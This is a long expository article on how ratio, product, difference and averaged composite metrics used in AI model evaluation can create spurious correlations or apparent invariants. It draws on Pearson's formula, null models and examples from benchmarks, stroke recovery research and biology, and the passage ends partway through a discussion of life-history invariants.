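# Spurious Structure from Ratio and Composite Metrics in Model Evaluation

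## What ratio and composite metrics are, and what counts as an artefact

In AI model evaluation, a composite metric is a number calculated from two or more measurements, called its components. A component might be a count of wrong answers or a count of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A ratio metric is a composite metric that divides one component by another, such as errors per thousand tokens. An index is a composite metric that averages several scores, with or without weights, such as the overall score used to rank models on a leaderboard.

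Published evaluations often use composite metrics, mostly for good reasons, but the calculation itself can create patterns. Two ratios can rise and fall together even though the quantities behind them are unrelated, and a product can stay level while both of its factors change. Such patterns are artefacts, meaning that the way of calculating the metric produces them and they would appear even if the components were unrelated.

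### Dividing, multiplying and averaging

Suppose one model makes 12 errors in 8,000 tokens and another makes 9 errors in 3,000. The first model makes more errors but has the lower error rate, 1.5 per thousand tokens compared with 3. Rates like these are common in text evaluation. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) defines several, including the number of checkable factual claims per 100 words. Translation reviewers who follow *Preliminary Stage*, a guide to scoring translations, often count penalty points per 1,000 words.

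Multiplication tends to appear where a system has to do two things at once. A filter for harmful requests should flag the harmful ones and let the harmless ones through. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests that it flags, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless requests that it passes. One score for such filters, which *The Dutch Draw* (2022) lists under the name G-mean 2, multiplies the two rates and takes the square root:

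$$G = \sqrt{TPR \times TNR}$$

A filter's G-mean is the geometric mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests it flags and the share of harmless requests it passes. A filter with rates of 0.9 and 0.4 has a G-mean of √0.36, or 0.6, which is close to the ordinary average of 0.65. But a filter with rates of 1 and 0 has a G-mean of 0 and an average of 0.5. Each rate is already a ratio metric calculated from two counts, so the G-mean depends on four counts, and a reader who sees only the 0.6 can't recover any of them.

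Leaderboards mostly publish weighted averages. A typical example is the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare language models. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted at 25%. Single evaluations carry between 5% and 15%. A model that gains ten points on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, weighted at 15%, gains 1.5 points on the index, while ten points on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents weighted at 5%, add only half a point. One of the nine evaluations, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, instead of a percentage. Converting it to a scale from 0 to 1 requires two constants that, like the weights, had to be chosen. The firm subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result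 to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5.

There is no standard way to construct these metrics. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found headline scores that follow quite different rules. Some weight every part equally, some weight by domain, and others count a result only if the run passes a check for cheating. Two benchmarks that both report a "safety score" can therefore have very little in common.

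### Why evaluators combine measurements

Someone choosing a model needs a ranking, which a set of separate scores does not supply. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building indices that compare countries, lists support for decision-makers as the first advantage of such indices and ease of interpretation as the second. It also warns that an index can hide a serious failing. For example, with four equally weighted categories, a model that scores 80, 40, 60 and 60 gets the same index, 60, as a model that scores 60 in every category. The handbook describes a debate in which one side prefers to keep a good set of indicators separate because it considers the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

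Researchers often combine measures only for convenience. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, merges four measures of safety and helpfulness into a score from 0 to 100 so that people can compare models at a glance. In other cases, the next step of the analysis needs a single number. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026), a paper on systems that look up documents before they answer, averages human ratings of each answer's completeness, conciseness and verifiability. This gives one human score per answer to correlate with older automatic metrics, which also give one number per answer.

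Another reason to use ratios is that they adjust for size. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examines 2,790 runs of AI agents that research a question on the web, and marks which segments of each run contain errors. Retrieval segments are the most common kind, so they can account for many errors even though only 2.9% of them are faulty, compared with 60.5% of decision segments. At those rates, 10,000 retrieval segments would contain 290 errors and 400 decision segments would contain 242, so an engineer who looked only at the counts would start by repairing the search tool. Similarly, Zhang, Xu and colleagues point out in *Penalizing Length* (2025) that translation reviewers who simply add up penalties can mark down a long, good translation more than a short, poor one.

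A single component is also easy to game. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) notes that on a test of whether an AI agent behaved safely, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe case. It also gets every safe case wrong, but a ranking based only on the share of unsafe cases caught would put it at the top. *NESSiE* (2026), a benchmark of basic safety behaviour, prevents this by pairing its tests. A model earns credit only if it withholds what it should in one test and gives out what it should in the other. This is the same as multiplying the two results, with a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0, so failing either test gives a score of 0.

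### The basic statistics

Five imaginary models are enough to show the handful of statistics that matter for composite metrics.

| Model | Errors | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 48 |
| B | 8 | 44 |
| C | 10 | 50 |
| D | 12 | 56 |
| E | 16 | 52 |

The mean number of errors is 10 and the mean length is 50 thousand tokens. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. For errors, the distances are −6, −2, 0, 2 and 6, so the average squared distance is 16 and the standard deviation is 4. The standard deviation of length is also 4, in thousands of tokens.

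Both standard deviations are 4, which is large relative to the mean of 10 errors but small relative to the mean length of 50. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.4 for errors and 0.08 for length, so the error counts vary five times as much in relative terms. This matters more for ratios than the standard deviation does, because the component with the larger coefficient of variation mostly determines how the ratio moves. Among these five models, errors per thousand tokens would differ mainly because the errors differ.

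Correlation, usually written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It runs from +1 (a perfect rising line) through 0 (no straight-line tendency) to −1 (a perfect falling line). To calculate it, we multiply each model's two distances from the mean, average the products, and divide by both standard deviations. Model A lies 6 below the mean on errors and 2 below on length, so its product is 12. The five products are 12, 12, 0, 12 and 12, which average 9.6. Dividing this by 4 × 4 gives a correlation of 0.6. Two quantities with a correlation of 0 can still be related, for example by a U-shaped curve.

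Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, applies the same idea to places in an order instead of values. The models run A, B, C, D, E from fewest errors to most, and B, A, C, E, D from shortest to longest. The two orders nearly agree, and their rank correlation is 0.8. Rank correlation is much less sensitive to extreme values than r. If model E had made 160 errors instead of 16, the orders and the rank correlation would be the same, but r would drop to 0.28.

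R² is the share of a quantity's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that a fitted line or formula accounts for. For a straight line with a single predictor, it equals r squared. Here that is 0.36, so length accounts for 36% of the variance in errors. Squaring removes the sign of r, so R² alone does not show whether the line rises or falls.

### Artefacts and null models

Now take four other models, chosen so that errors and length have nothing to do with each other.

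| Model | Errors | Tokens (thousands) | Errors per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Q | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| R | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| S | 30 | 10 | 3 |

The two models that write less average 20 errors, and so do the two that write more. The correlation between errors and length is exactly 0, but the correlation between the error *rate* and length is −0.53. Someone who plotted the error rate against length might wrongly conclude that longer answers go with more careful work. Length is both the denominator of the rate and the variable on the other axis, so dividing by a larger number is enough to create the slope. The statistician Karl Pearson warned about this kind of problem in the 1890s.

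How would anyone notice this in real data, where nobody has arranged the components to be unrelated? The usual tool is a null model: a simulated or shuffled version of the data in which the supposed relationship is absent, so that whatever the metric still shows must come from somewhere else. With four models it is possible to do the whole thing by hand. Leave the error counts where they are and deal out the four lengths again, two of 5 and two of 10, in every possible way. There are six ways:

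| Who gets the two short lengths | Number of ways | Correlation of errors with length | Correlation of error rate with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low-error models | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Both high-error models | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| One of each | 4 | 0 | −0.53 |
| Average over all six | | 0 | −0.36 |

Shuffling removes any systematic link between errors and length, and the correlation between them averages 0. The correlation between error rate and length still averages −0.36, so 0 is the wrong baseline for the −0.53 in the original data. Four of the six shuffles give exactly −0.53, which makes that value typical even when errors and length have no systematic link.

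The number of possible shuffles grows quickly with the number of models, so analysts draw a few thousand at random and check whether the observed value stands out from the shuffled ones. The shuffle must keep each component's values unchanged and break only the link between components, because the size of the artefact depends on how much each component varies.

### Three complaints about a combined number

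People mean different things when they call a metric misleading. Sometimes they mean that the number is wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested software that estimates translation quality by giving it increasingly long passages of professional translation, which they treated as error-free. On one system, MetricX-24 QE, scores fell by 4 to 8 points out of 100, depending on the language, when the passage grew from one segment to five. If the added text had no errors, the lower score is a mistake, and the remedy is a more accurate metric.

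Or they may accept the pattern but dispute its cause. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, 17.4% of the segments in failed runs are errors, against 6.3% in successful ones. The errors may have caused the failures, but hard questions could also have caused both. A null model can't distinguish between these explanations, because the difference is real and will stand out from any shuffle of the data. Distinguishing between them requires comparing runs on questions of equal difficulty.

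Neither complaint applies to models P to S. Every rate in their table is correct (30 errors in 5,000 tokens is 6 per thousand), so more careful counting would not change the slope. Errors and length are unrelated, so there is no hidden cause to find. The arithmetic produced the pattern, and only patterns produced this way are artefacts. The same arithmetic can also hide a real relationship. If a model makes 10 errors in 5,000 tokens and then makes 15 in 10,000, its errors have risen with length, but its error rate has fallen from 2 to 1.5 per thousand tokens.

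## How a shared component creates a correlation

*Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates over short time scales* (O'Meara and Beaulieu, 2024) retells a story Pearson used in 1897 to explain the problem. An imp secretly shuffles the bones of many skeletons, so the thigh bone, shin bone and upper arm bone in each set are unrelated. A biologist who doesn't know this measures the bones and divides both leg measurements by the arm measurement to allow for body size. The two ratios are highly correlated, which looks like evidence that each set of bones came from one animal.

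The arm bone causes the correlation. An unusually short arm bone makes both ratios high, and an unusually long one makes both low, whatever the leg bones are like. Token counts can have the same effect in model evaluation. If an evaluator divides both errors and refusals by the number of tokens, both rates tend to be high for a terse model and low for a wordy one. The token count is then a shared component, meaning one that enters both sides of a comparison.

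### Two ratios with the same divisor

Pearson also worked out how large the effect should be. Suppose x is 3% above its mean and z is 2% above its own mean. The ratio x/z is then about 1% above its usual value, because relative deviations subtract when one quantity divides another. Both x/z and y/z have the deviation of z subtracted from them, and this common part makes them correlate. With v for the coefficient of variation and r for a correlation, Pearson's approximation for two ratios with a common divisor is:

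$$r_{x/z,\;y/z} \approx \frac{r_{xy}v_xv_y - r_{xz}v_xv_z - r_{yz}v_yv_z + v_z^2}{\sqrt{v_x^2+v_z^2-2r_{xz}v_xv_z}\;\sqrt{v_y^2+v_z^2-2r_{yz}v_yv_z}}$$

If the components are unrelated, every term that contains a correlation between them disappears, and only the variation of the divisor remains on the top line:

$$r_{x/z,\;y/z} \approx \frac{v_z^2}{\sqrt{(v_x^2+v_z^2)(v_y^2+v_z^2)}}$$

When all three components have the same coefficient of variation, the correlation between the ratios is 0.5. Udny Yule, who derives the formula in his textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, expected a value near 0.5 for bones grouped at random. He also set an exercise using Pearson's skull measurements, in which the coefficients of variation are 3.89% for breadth, 3.50% for height and 3.24% for length. With these values, the formula gives a correlation of 0.43 between breadth/length and height/length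 when the three measurements are drawn at random from different skulls.

The artefact can be much larger if the divisor varies more than the numerators, which is plausible for language models because some write far longer answers than others. Suppose eight models each make either 190 or 210 errors, refuse either 95 or 105 times, and write either 300,000 or 500,000 tokens, with one model for each combination. Errors, refusals and length are exactly uncorrelated. The coefficient of variation is 0.05 for errors and for refusals, but 0.25 for length.

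| Length of output | Errors per thousand tokens | Refusals per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 tokens | 0.63 or 0.70 | 0.32 or 0.35 |
| 500,000 tokens | 0.38 or 0.42 | 0.19 or 0.21 |

The correlation between the two rates is 0.96, as the formula predicts (25/26). The rates only separate terse models from wordy ones, but a researcher who had only the rates might conclude that models which refuse a lot also make a lot of errors, and perhaps suggest that poor training causes both.

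Real counts usually grow with length, which changes the result. Suppose all three components vary equally, errors and refusals each have a correlation of 0.8 with length, and they have no other connection. The raw counts then correlate at 0.64 because longer outputs contain more of both. Pearson's full formula gives only 0.1 for the two rates, so here dividing by length removes most of a misleading correlation instead of creating one. People who use rates generally have this situation in mind. In *A Study of Index Correlations*, Brown, Greenwood and Wood (1914) asked whether deaths from two diseases, in districts of different sizes, were associated apart from their common relation to population. Dividing by population answers that question well only if deaths are nearly proportional to population.

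The formula requires every component to have a nonzero mean and every divisor to have a small coefficient of variation, as Tu (2016) notes in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*. If a divisor can come close to zero, a few very large ratios can dominate the correlation, and the formula can't be used to estimate its size.

Plotting a rate against its own divisor produces a slope in the same way, as with models P to S. For unrelated components the expected correlation between x/z and z is

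$$r_{x/z,\;z} \approx \frac{-v_z}{\sqrt{v_x^2+v_z^2}}$$

For those four models, the formula gives a correlation of −0.55, close to the actual −0.53, even though the coefficients of variation (0.5 for errors and 0.33 for length) are rather large for this approximation.

O'Meara and Beaulieu argue that measurement error accounts for most of a pattern biologists may have misread for decades, in which evolution appears to run faster over short periods than over long ones. The pattern appears in data ranging from genomes to fossils, and some researchers have called for new theory to explain it. An evolutionary rate is an amount of change divided by a length of time. Errors in measuring a body or a DNA sequence don't shrink when the interval is short, so dividing them by a short interval gives a high rate. O'Meara and Beaulieu tested this by shuffling the amounts of change among the time intervals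 and recalculating the rates. In their largest dataset, with 5,886 observations, a curve fitted to the real rates explained 86.9% of the variation, while curves fitted to shuffled rates explained 85.6% on average. The difference is statistically significant, but it is a tiny part of the apparent pattern. An evaluator who finds that errors per step fall as tasks get longer has good reason to run the same check.

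### Gains compared with starting scores

Subtraction can create the same kind of correlation as division. Let X be a score before some treatment and Y the score after it, so the gain is Y − X. For a given Y, a lower X means a larger gain. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs* (Berrie, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) recounts Oldham's 1962 warning that this arithmetic alone produces a negative correlation between a change and its starting value.

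The exact size follows from the definitions. Multiplying each X's distance from its mean by the distance of the matching gain, and averaging, gives rσ_Xσ_Y − σ_X², where r is the correlation between X and Y and σ is a standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviations of X and of the gain, and cancelling one σ_X, leaves:

$$r(X,\,Y-X) = \frac{r\sigma_Y-\sigma_X}{\sqrt{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2-2r\sigma_X\sigma_Y}}$$

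This formula is exact, unlike Pearson's. Suppose twenty models all have a true ability of 50%, and an evaluator tests each one twice, with 100 fresh questions each time. Chance moves each score by about 5 points, and a model's first score doesn't predict its second, so r = 0. With equal spreads, the formula gives a correlation of −1/√2, or about −0.71, between a model's first score and its change. Scores tend to rise for models that started low and fall for those that started high, although no model's ability has changed.

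The table gives the correlation between starting score and gain for other cases, which differ in how widely the second scores spread compared with the first.

| σ_Y/σ_X | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.55 | −0.19 | +0.22 |
| 1 | −0.71 | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| 0.5 | −0.89 | −0.87 | −0.89 |
| 0.3 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.97 |

If the second scores spread half as widely as the first, the correlation is close to −0.9 whether the first score predicts the second well or not at all. In general, when σ_Y is smaller than σ_X, the correlation can't be weaker than −√(1 − σ_Y²/σ_X²). A ceiling on the scale reduces σ_Y in this way, because high scorers have no room to rise and the second scores bunch near the top.

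This arithmetic was central to a dispute in stroke research. Doctors score a patient's arm movement on the Fugl-Meyer scale, which has a maximum of 66, within two weeks of the stroke and again three or six months later. Five studies from 2015 onwards, covering more than 500 patients, reported that most patients recover about 70% of the movement they have lost. This became known as the proportional recovery rule. Many studies also reported that the first score explained 80% to 90% or more of the variance in recovery, which is extraordinarily high for human behaviour. If so, therapy would make almost no difference to patients who follow the rule.

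An earlier analysis had found little reason to worry that the arithmetic of change scores was responsible. The classic correlation of −0.71 arises only when first and second scores are unrelated, and two scores from one patient usually agree quite well. Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018), in *Recovery after stroke*, replied that this argument omits the spread of the scores. The final scores vary much less than the first ones because patients improve, the scale has a maximum, and researchers exclude the patients who fail to recover as predicted.

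Only one study, of 30 people, allowed a patient-by-patient check. Across the whole group, first scores correlated at 0.80 with final scores and at −0.49 with recovery. When the seven "non-fitters", who had not recovered as the rule predicts, were excluded, the correlation with recovery strengthened to −0.95, while the correlation with final scores fell to 0.75. Excluding them also cut the ratio of the spread of final scores to the spread of first scores from 0.88 to 0.36. Since a patient's final score is the first score plus the recovery, predicting one from the first score also predicts the other, with exactly the same errors. Yet among the remaining patients, these predictions explain 90% of the variance in recovery (0.95 squared) and only 56% of the variance in final scores.

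For other studies, Hope and colleagues had to estimate the ratio of spreads from published summaries. One study had reported that the first score explained 94% of the variance in recovery among 146 patients. Its estimated ratio was 0.158, so by the formula the first score must explain at least 97.5%, whatever the relationship between first and final scores. The estimate comes from interquartile ranges, so the small mismatch with 94% means little. I would not put much weight on any one of these reconstructions, but the 94% figure can't count as evidence that doctors can predict patients' final scores.

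Hope and colleagues also simulated patients who all gained 33 points, up to the maximum score of 66, so none recovered in proportion to what they had lost. First scores still correlated with recovery at −0.90, and at −0.88 after the final scores were shuffled among the patients. Hope and colleagues claim only that these correlations do not establish the recovery rule, not that the rule is false. In one dataset of 76 patients, the final scores varied more than the first scores, and the formula gives a correlation of −0.05, which fits all patients recovering by a similar amount.

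### Do weaker models gain the most?

Claims that a prompting or training method helps weaker models most also compare gains with starting scores. Suppose the scores of a group of models have a standard deviation of 15 points before the method and 9 points after it, because the best models are now close to 100%. The ratio of the standard deviations is 0.6, so the correlation between starting score and gain must be between −0.8 and −1. Reporting a correlation of −0.85 as a discovery about the method therefore adds very little information beyond the two standard deviations.

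If the scores are accurate, the weaker models did gain more points. But the method may not be especially suited to weak models, since the strong ones may have had few wrong answers left to correct. Noise is a separate problem that is easier to fix. An evaluator can run the baseline twice, rank the models by one run and calculate their gains from the other, so that the same noise no longer affects both the ranking and the gains.

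The effect doesn't appear in every dataset. *KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models on questions about medicine, finance and law that need long factual answers. Each model answered every question both as a single prompt and at the end of a conversation of two to five turns. Most models scored lower on factual accuracy in the conversations. In the published scores, the correlation between a model's single-question score and its change in the conversations is −0.01, so the weaker models lost about as many points as the stronger ones. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.91, and the spread grew from 3.0 points to 3.2 in the conversations. With these values, the formula gives a correlation close to zero.

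### Percentage changes

Evaluators often report a relative drop, (A − B)/A, where A is the accuracy under normal conditions and B the accuracy under some difficulty. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, use such a measure to find out whether models rely on their written reasoning. They replace the reasoning with random content and divide the fall in accuracy by the largest fall possible. The model DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 99.6% to 27.8% on addition problems, a relative drop of 72%. Their argument for dividing is sensible: a model that falls from 0.9 to 0 and one that falls from 0.7 to 0 have both failed completely, and the raw drops would hide this. (Scores that report the fraction of a gap recovered have a similar form and raise further problems.)

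Plotting the relative drop against A puts A on both axes, because the drop equals 1 − B/A. If A and B are unrelated and vary equally, the expected correlation is +0.71, and better models will seem more fragile.

But A and B usually *are* related, because a model that does well under normal conditions tends to do fairly well under difficulty too. What correlation should we then expect if good and bad models really suffer the same percentage loss? Tu's answer starts from what an equal percentage loss does to the scores. Cutting every score by 20% cuts the mean and the standard deviation by 20% as well, and leaves the coefficient of variation unchanged. Tu therefore sets the two coefficients of variation equal in Pearson's formula, which gives an expected correlation between A and the relative drop of

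$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r_{AB}}{2}}$$

Testing against this value instead of 0 can reverse a conclusion. In 47 dental lesions, the correlation between the depth of a gum pocket before surgery and its percentage reduction afterwards was 0.354. This is significantly different from 0 by a standard test (p = 0.015), which suggests that deeper pockets improved more. But depths before and after surgery correlated at only 0.207, so the expected correlation is 0.63, close to the 0.64 in Tu's simulations. The observed correlation is significantly below 0.63 (p = 0.014), and Tu concludes that deeper pockets improved less in percentage terms. This test assumes accurate measurements and gives more false positives as measurement error grows.

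One example in the KnowMT-Bench data is the number of tokens a model writes per correct fact, which rose for 12 of the 13 models in conversation. The terse models seem to have the largest percentage increases. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 367 to 544 (48%), while Gemini-2.5-Pro, the wordiest, went from 674 to 697 (3%). Over all 13 models, the correlation between the starting value and the percentage increase is −0.57. This is significant when tested against 0 (p = 0.04), but not when tested against −0.24, the expected value given by Tu's method (p = 0.19).

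Chen and colleagues do not claim that terse models are affected most, and thirteen models are too few to settle the question. They also capped each reply at 1,024 tokens, which may have stopped the wordiest models from getting much wordier.

### Is the correlation really spurious?

Pearson called these correlations spurious, and statisticians have argued about the word ever since. Yule pointed out early on that if two ratios are unrelated, multiplying each by their common divisor makes the original measurements correlate. According to *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, whether the ratios or the measurements mislead therefore depends on which of them the causes act on directly. If a model makes errors at random as it writes, it may have a natural error rate, and the error count then follows from how much it writes. But the count is more basic if the model has learned ten false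 claims and may include all ten in its output regardless of length.

Prairie and Bird (1989), in *Some misconceptions about the spurious correlation problem in the ecological literature*, distinguish a spurious correlation from a spurious inference. In their example, ecologists measured bacteria and organic matter per gram of dry lake sediment and found that the two were correlated. The correlation was valid for concentrations, but it was a mistake to read it as a link between bacteria and organic matter alone, without regard to the sediment. Prairie and Bird accept a correlation between ratios if the data suit correlation analysis, the ratios themselves are of interest, and the ratios do not share a large measurement error. They complain that ecologists had thrown out legitimate findings because of Pearson's warning.

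I think they are right about the word, but the practical danger remains because people who calculate errors and refusals per token usually want to know about errors and refusals themselves. With the eight imaginary models above, a user will meet more errors and refusals in a thousand tokens from a terse model than from a verbose one, but the models prone to refusing are not more prone to error.

Berrie and colleagues use the term "tautological associations" and recommend drawing a causal diagram to spot them. An arrow runs from each cause to its effect. A quantity calculated from others gets a double outline, and double-lined arrows run into it from its components. In one of their examples, national income and carbon emissions are each divided by population. Arrows run from population into both per-person figures, so the figures would be associated even if income and emissions had no effect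 on each other. They suggest drawing every component before deciding whether the question concerns the calculated quantities or the components. For errors per token and refusals per token, arrows would run from the token count into both rates.

A constant divisor creates no artefact. Its coefficient of variation is 0, so Pearson's formula gives a correlation of 0 for unrelated numerators. Tomova, Walmsley and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of methods for analysing compositional data*, examined this by simulating 10,000 health datasets of 1,000 people each, with known true effects. The total was fixed in the data on daily activities, which add up to 24 hours for everyone, and varied in the data on calorie intake. A model that used shares of the total was mathematically equivalent to one that used the raw amounts when the total was fixed, but their estimates could differ radically when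 it varied.

Ordinary benchmark accuracy does not create this kind of correlation, because if every model answers the same 500 questions, dividing by 500 only changes the units. The problem can arise when the divisor depends on the model, for example when an evaluator counts only the questions that a model chose to answer.

### Entering the divisor as a separate variable

When the divisor does vary and the question is about the numerators, statisticians often recommend leaving the ratio out. Kronmal (1993), in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited*, lists earlier warnings by Pearson, Jerzy Neyman and the growth researcher James Tanner, says that people had largely ignored them, and advises against using ratios in regression at all. The usual alternative is to keep the raw counts and enter the divisor as a variable of its own:

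$$\text{errors} = a + b \times \text{refusals} + c \times \text{tokens} + \text{noise}$$

Here *b* is the number of extra errors associated with each extra refusal among models that write the same amount. For the eight imaginary models, *b* is exactly 0.

Firebaugh and Gibbs (1986), in *Using Ratio Variables to Control for Population Size*, defend ratios against this advice. Their simulations suggest that regressions with ratios have a bad name only because researchers usually leave out one of the terms. Dividing the whole equation above by the number of tokens shows which term it is:

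$$\frac{\text{errors}}{\text{tokens}} = a \times \frac{1}{\text{tokens}} + b \times \frac{\text{refusals}}{\text{tokens}} + c + \frac{\text{noise}}{\text{tokens}}$$

Most people regress one rate on the other and leave out the 1/tokens term. The Stata (2005) mailing list, for users of the statistics program, has the same equation with population in place of tokens, and a warning that leaving out any term causes problems. For the eight models, regressing the error rate on the refusal rate alone gives a slope of 1.92, as though each refusal came with nearly two errors. Adding 1/tokens to the regression brings the slope to 0.

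Firebaugh and Gibbs found that, with the missing term restored, the ratio method did better than the separate control variable. Aldama and Bisbee, also using simulated data, found the opposite in most of their settings and recommend the control variable. The disagreement probably has to do with noise. Counts from large units tend to vary more than counts from small ones, and dividing by size evens this out. *Ratio Variables in Aggregate Data Analysis* (Bollen and Ward, 1979) lists this as one of three reasons for using ratios. In simulations without such uneven noise, dividing helps less.

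Firebaugh and Gibbs also disagree with the rule that a ratio is acceptable only if the ratio itself is of interest. In earlier work they had argued that dividing by a confounding variable does not by itself bias an estimate, and that theoretical interest is a poor guide to when ratios are safe. This seems correct for a regression with all its terms, but evaluation papers tend to report plain correlations between rates, which omit one of those terms. Kuh and Meyer (1955), in *Correlation and Regression Estimates when the Data are Ratios*, worked out when a correlation between ratios equals the partial correlation of their numerators, the correlation that remains after allowing for the divisor. In the case of errors and refusals that each correlate at 0.8 with length, the partial correlation is 0, but the correlation between the rates is 0.1.

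Controlling for size does not always solve the problem either. Rohr and Martin (2024), in *How (Not) to Control for Population Size in Ecological Analyses*, warn that social scientists have borrowed both ratios and size controls from fields where they suit the data and used them in settings where they may not. An evaluation may also cover only a dozen models, which leaves little information for estimating the extra coefficient that a size control adds.

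### The token costs in KnowMT-Bench

Besides tokens per correct fact, KnowMT-Bench measures tokens per contradicted fact, where a contradicted fact is a point in the reference answer that the model's answer gets wrong. Both metrics divide the length of the whole answer by a number of facts, so the shared component here is the numerator. The two metrics are positively correlated across models, with an R² of 0.79. Chen and colleagues attribute this to model behaviour, concluding that most models are uniformly concise or uniformly verbose rather than economical with correct information in particular.

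They anticipate the objection that the formulas produce the correlation, and argue against it with an example in an appendix. If an answer of 100 tokens contains five correct facts, it uses 20 tokens per correct fact, whether it contradicts no reference facts or five. One metric can therefore change while the other stays the same. They acknowledge that length could be a confounding variable, but conclude that the correlation is an empirical finding and "not a mathematical artifact".

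The example shows that one metric does not determine the other, but Pearson never claimed that it did. The imp can combine the same thigh bone and arm bone with a long or a short shin bone, which changes one ratio but not the other. The ratios still correlate across many sets of shuffled bones. This kind of artefact is a tendency over a whole dataset, so no single example can rule it out.

Pearson's approximation has the same form for a shared numerator as for a shared divisor, so it can be used to estimate the correlation here. If length and the two fact counts were unrelated and varied equally, the correlation would be 0.5 and R² would be 0.25, well below 0.79. But length varies much more than the fact counts do. Across the 26 published results (13 models in two settings), the share of reference facts that a model covers has a coefficient of variation of about 0.16, and the share that it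 contradicts has one of about 0.21. Answer length, estimated roughly by multiplying each model's tokens per correct fact by the share of facts it covers, has a coefficient of variation of about 0.41. With these values, the two ratios would correlate at about 0.83 even if their components were unrelated, for an R² of 0.69.

That estimate is crude because the benchmark averages the ratios question by question and, when an answer contradicts nothing, fills in the largest value found on other questions. Still, most of the 0.79 is expected from dividing widely varying lengths by much steadier numbers of facts. The difference between 0.69 and 0.79 is too small to interpret with so rough a method.

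Some models do write several times as much as others to convey a similar number of facts, and the correlation reflects that. But it can't show that these models are uniformly verbose, because both metrics use the length of the whole answer, whether they count correct facts or false ones. A model that stated its correct facts in one sentence and then wrote a page about a single error would have a high number of tokens per fact on both. To find out whether models are equally wordy in both kinds of statement, an evaluator would have to count the tokens in correct and false statements separately. KnowMT-Bench already splits each answer into individual statements and labels them, so most of the work for such a count is done.

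## How a ratio or product can look constant when it is not

A shared component can also make a ratio look constant. By the early 2000s, biologists had reported ratios that seemed to be the same in species of very different sizes, such as a mammal's weight at weaning divided by its mother's weight. They called these ratios invariants, and some suspected they had a deep common cause. Their regressions usually explained 70% to 97% of the variation, while an average study in ecology or evolution explains about 5%. Nee, Colegrave and colleagues (2005) showed in *The Illusion of Invariant Quantities in Life Histories* that random numbers give the same result.

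### A slope of 1 on a log-log plot

Let w be the weaning weight, m the mother's weight and c the ratio w/m. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so

$$\ln w = \ln m + \ln c$$

If c is the same for every species, a plot of ln w against ln m is a straight line with a slope of 1. Biologists made this plot, found a slope close to 1 and concluded that c was constant. But the slope is also 1 when c varies widely, as long as it varies independently of m. A regression slope is the covariance of the two variables (the average product of their distances from the mean) divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. Here that gives

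$$\text{slope} = \frac{\text{cov}(\ln m, \ln w)}{\text{var}(\ln m)} = 1 + \frac{\text{cov}(\ln m, \ln c)}{\text{var}(\ln m)}$$

and the last term is zero when c is unrelated to m. The 1 appears because w is a fraction of m, so the regression partly compares m with itself.

The high R² has a similar origin. The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so var(ln w) is var(ln m) plus var(ln c). The line accounts for the first part only:

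$$R^2 = \frac{\text{var}(\ln m)}{\text{var}(\ln m) + \text{var}(\ln c)}$$

Nee and colleagues simulated 50 species. They drew ln m from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, which gave weights from 0.001 to almost 7,000 units, and drew c uniformly between 0 and 1. The slope was not significantly different from 1, and R² was 0.94. Over 1,000 repetitions, R² averaged 0.90. This matches the formula, which gives R² = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90 because ln m has a variance of 9 and ln c has a variance of 1. Yet the ratio in these data is far from constant, with the middle 95% of its values running from 0.025 to 0.975, a 39-fold range.

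R² is high because the weights cover a wide range. For bell-shaped data on a log scale, the middle 95% cover about four standard deviations. If those values span M powers of ten for the quantity on the horizontal axis and K for the ratio, the formula for R² becomes M²/(M² + K²). The table shows R² when the ratio varies tenfold (K = 1).

| Powers of ten on the horizontal axis | R² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
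| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.97 |

Biologists were most impressed by invariants that held over several powers of ten, which is where a high R² is easiest to get.

In one of the real cases, the ecologist Eric Charnov had regressed the number of eggs a bird species lays per year on its adult death rate, and found a slope close to 1 with an R² of 0.84. When Nee and colleagues put the variances from Charnov's data into their formula, they also got 0.84. The death rate divided by the number of eggs ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 in the data, although the biologist John Maynard Smith had written that it was about 0.2 for birds as different as the tree sparrow and the wandering albatross. In a population of stable size, this ratio is essentially the chance that an egg survives to breeding age, so it has to lie between 0 and 1.

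### Two meanings of "invariant"

Charnov was among the biologists who replied. In *Comment on "The Illusion of Invariant Quantities in Life Histories"*, Savage, White and colleagues (2006) objected that Nee and colleagues had confused two definitions of invariance, that their null model did not match the observed data, and that their results were largely inconsequential for the theory.

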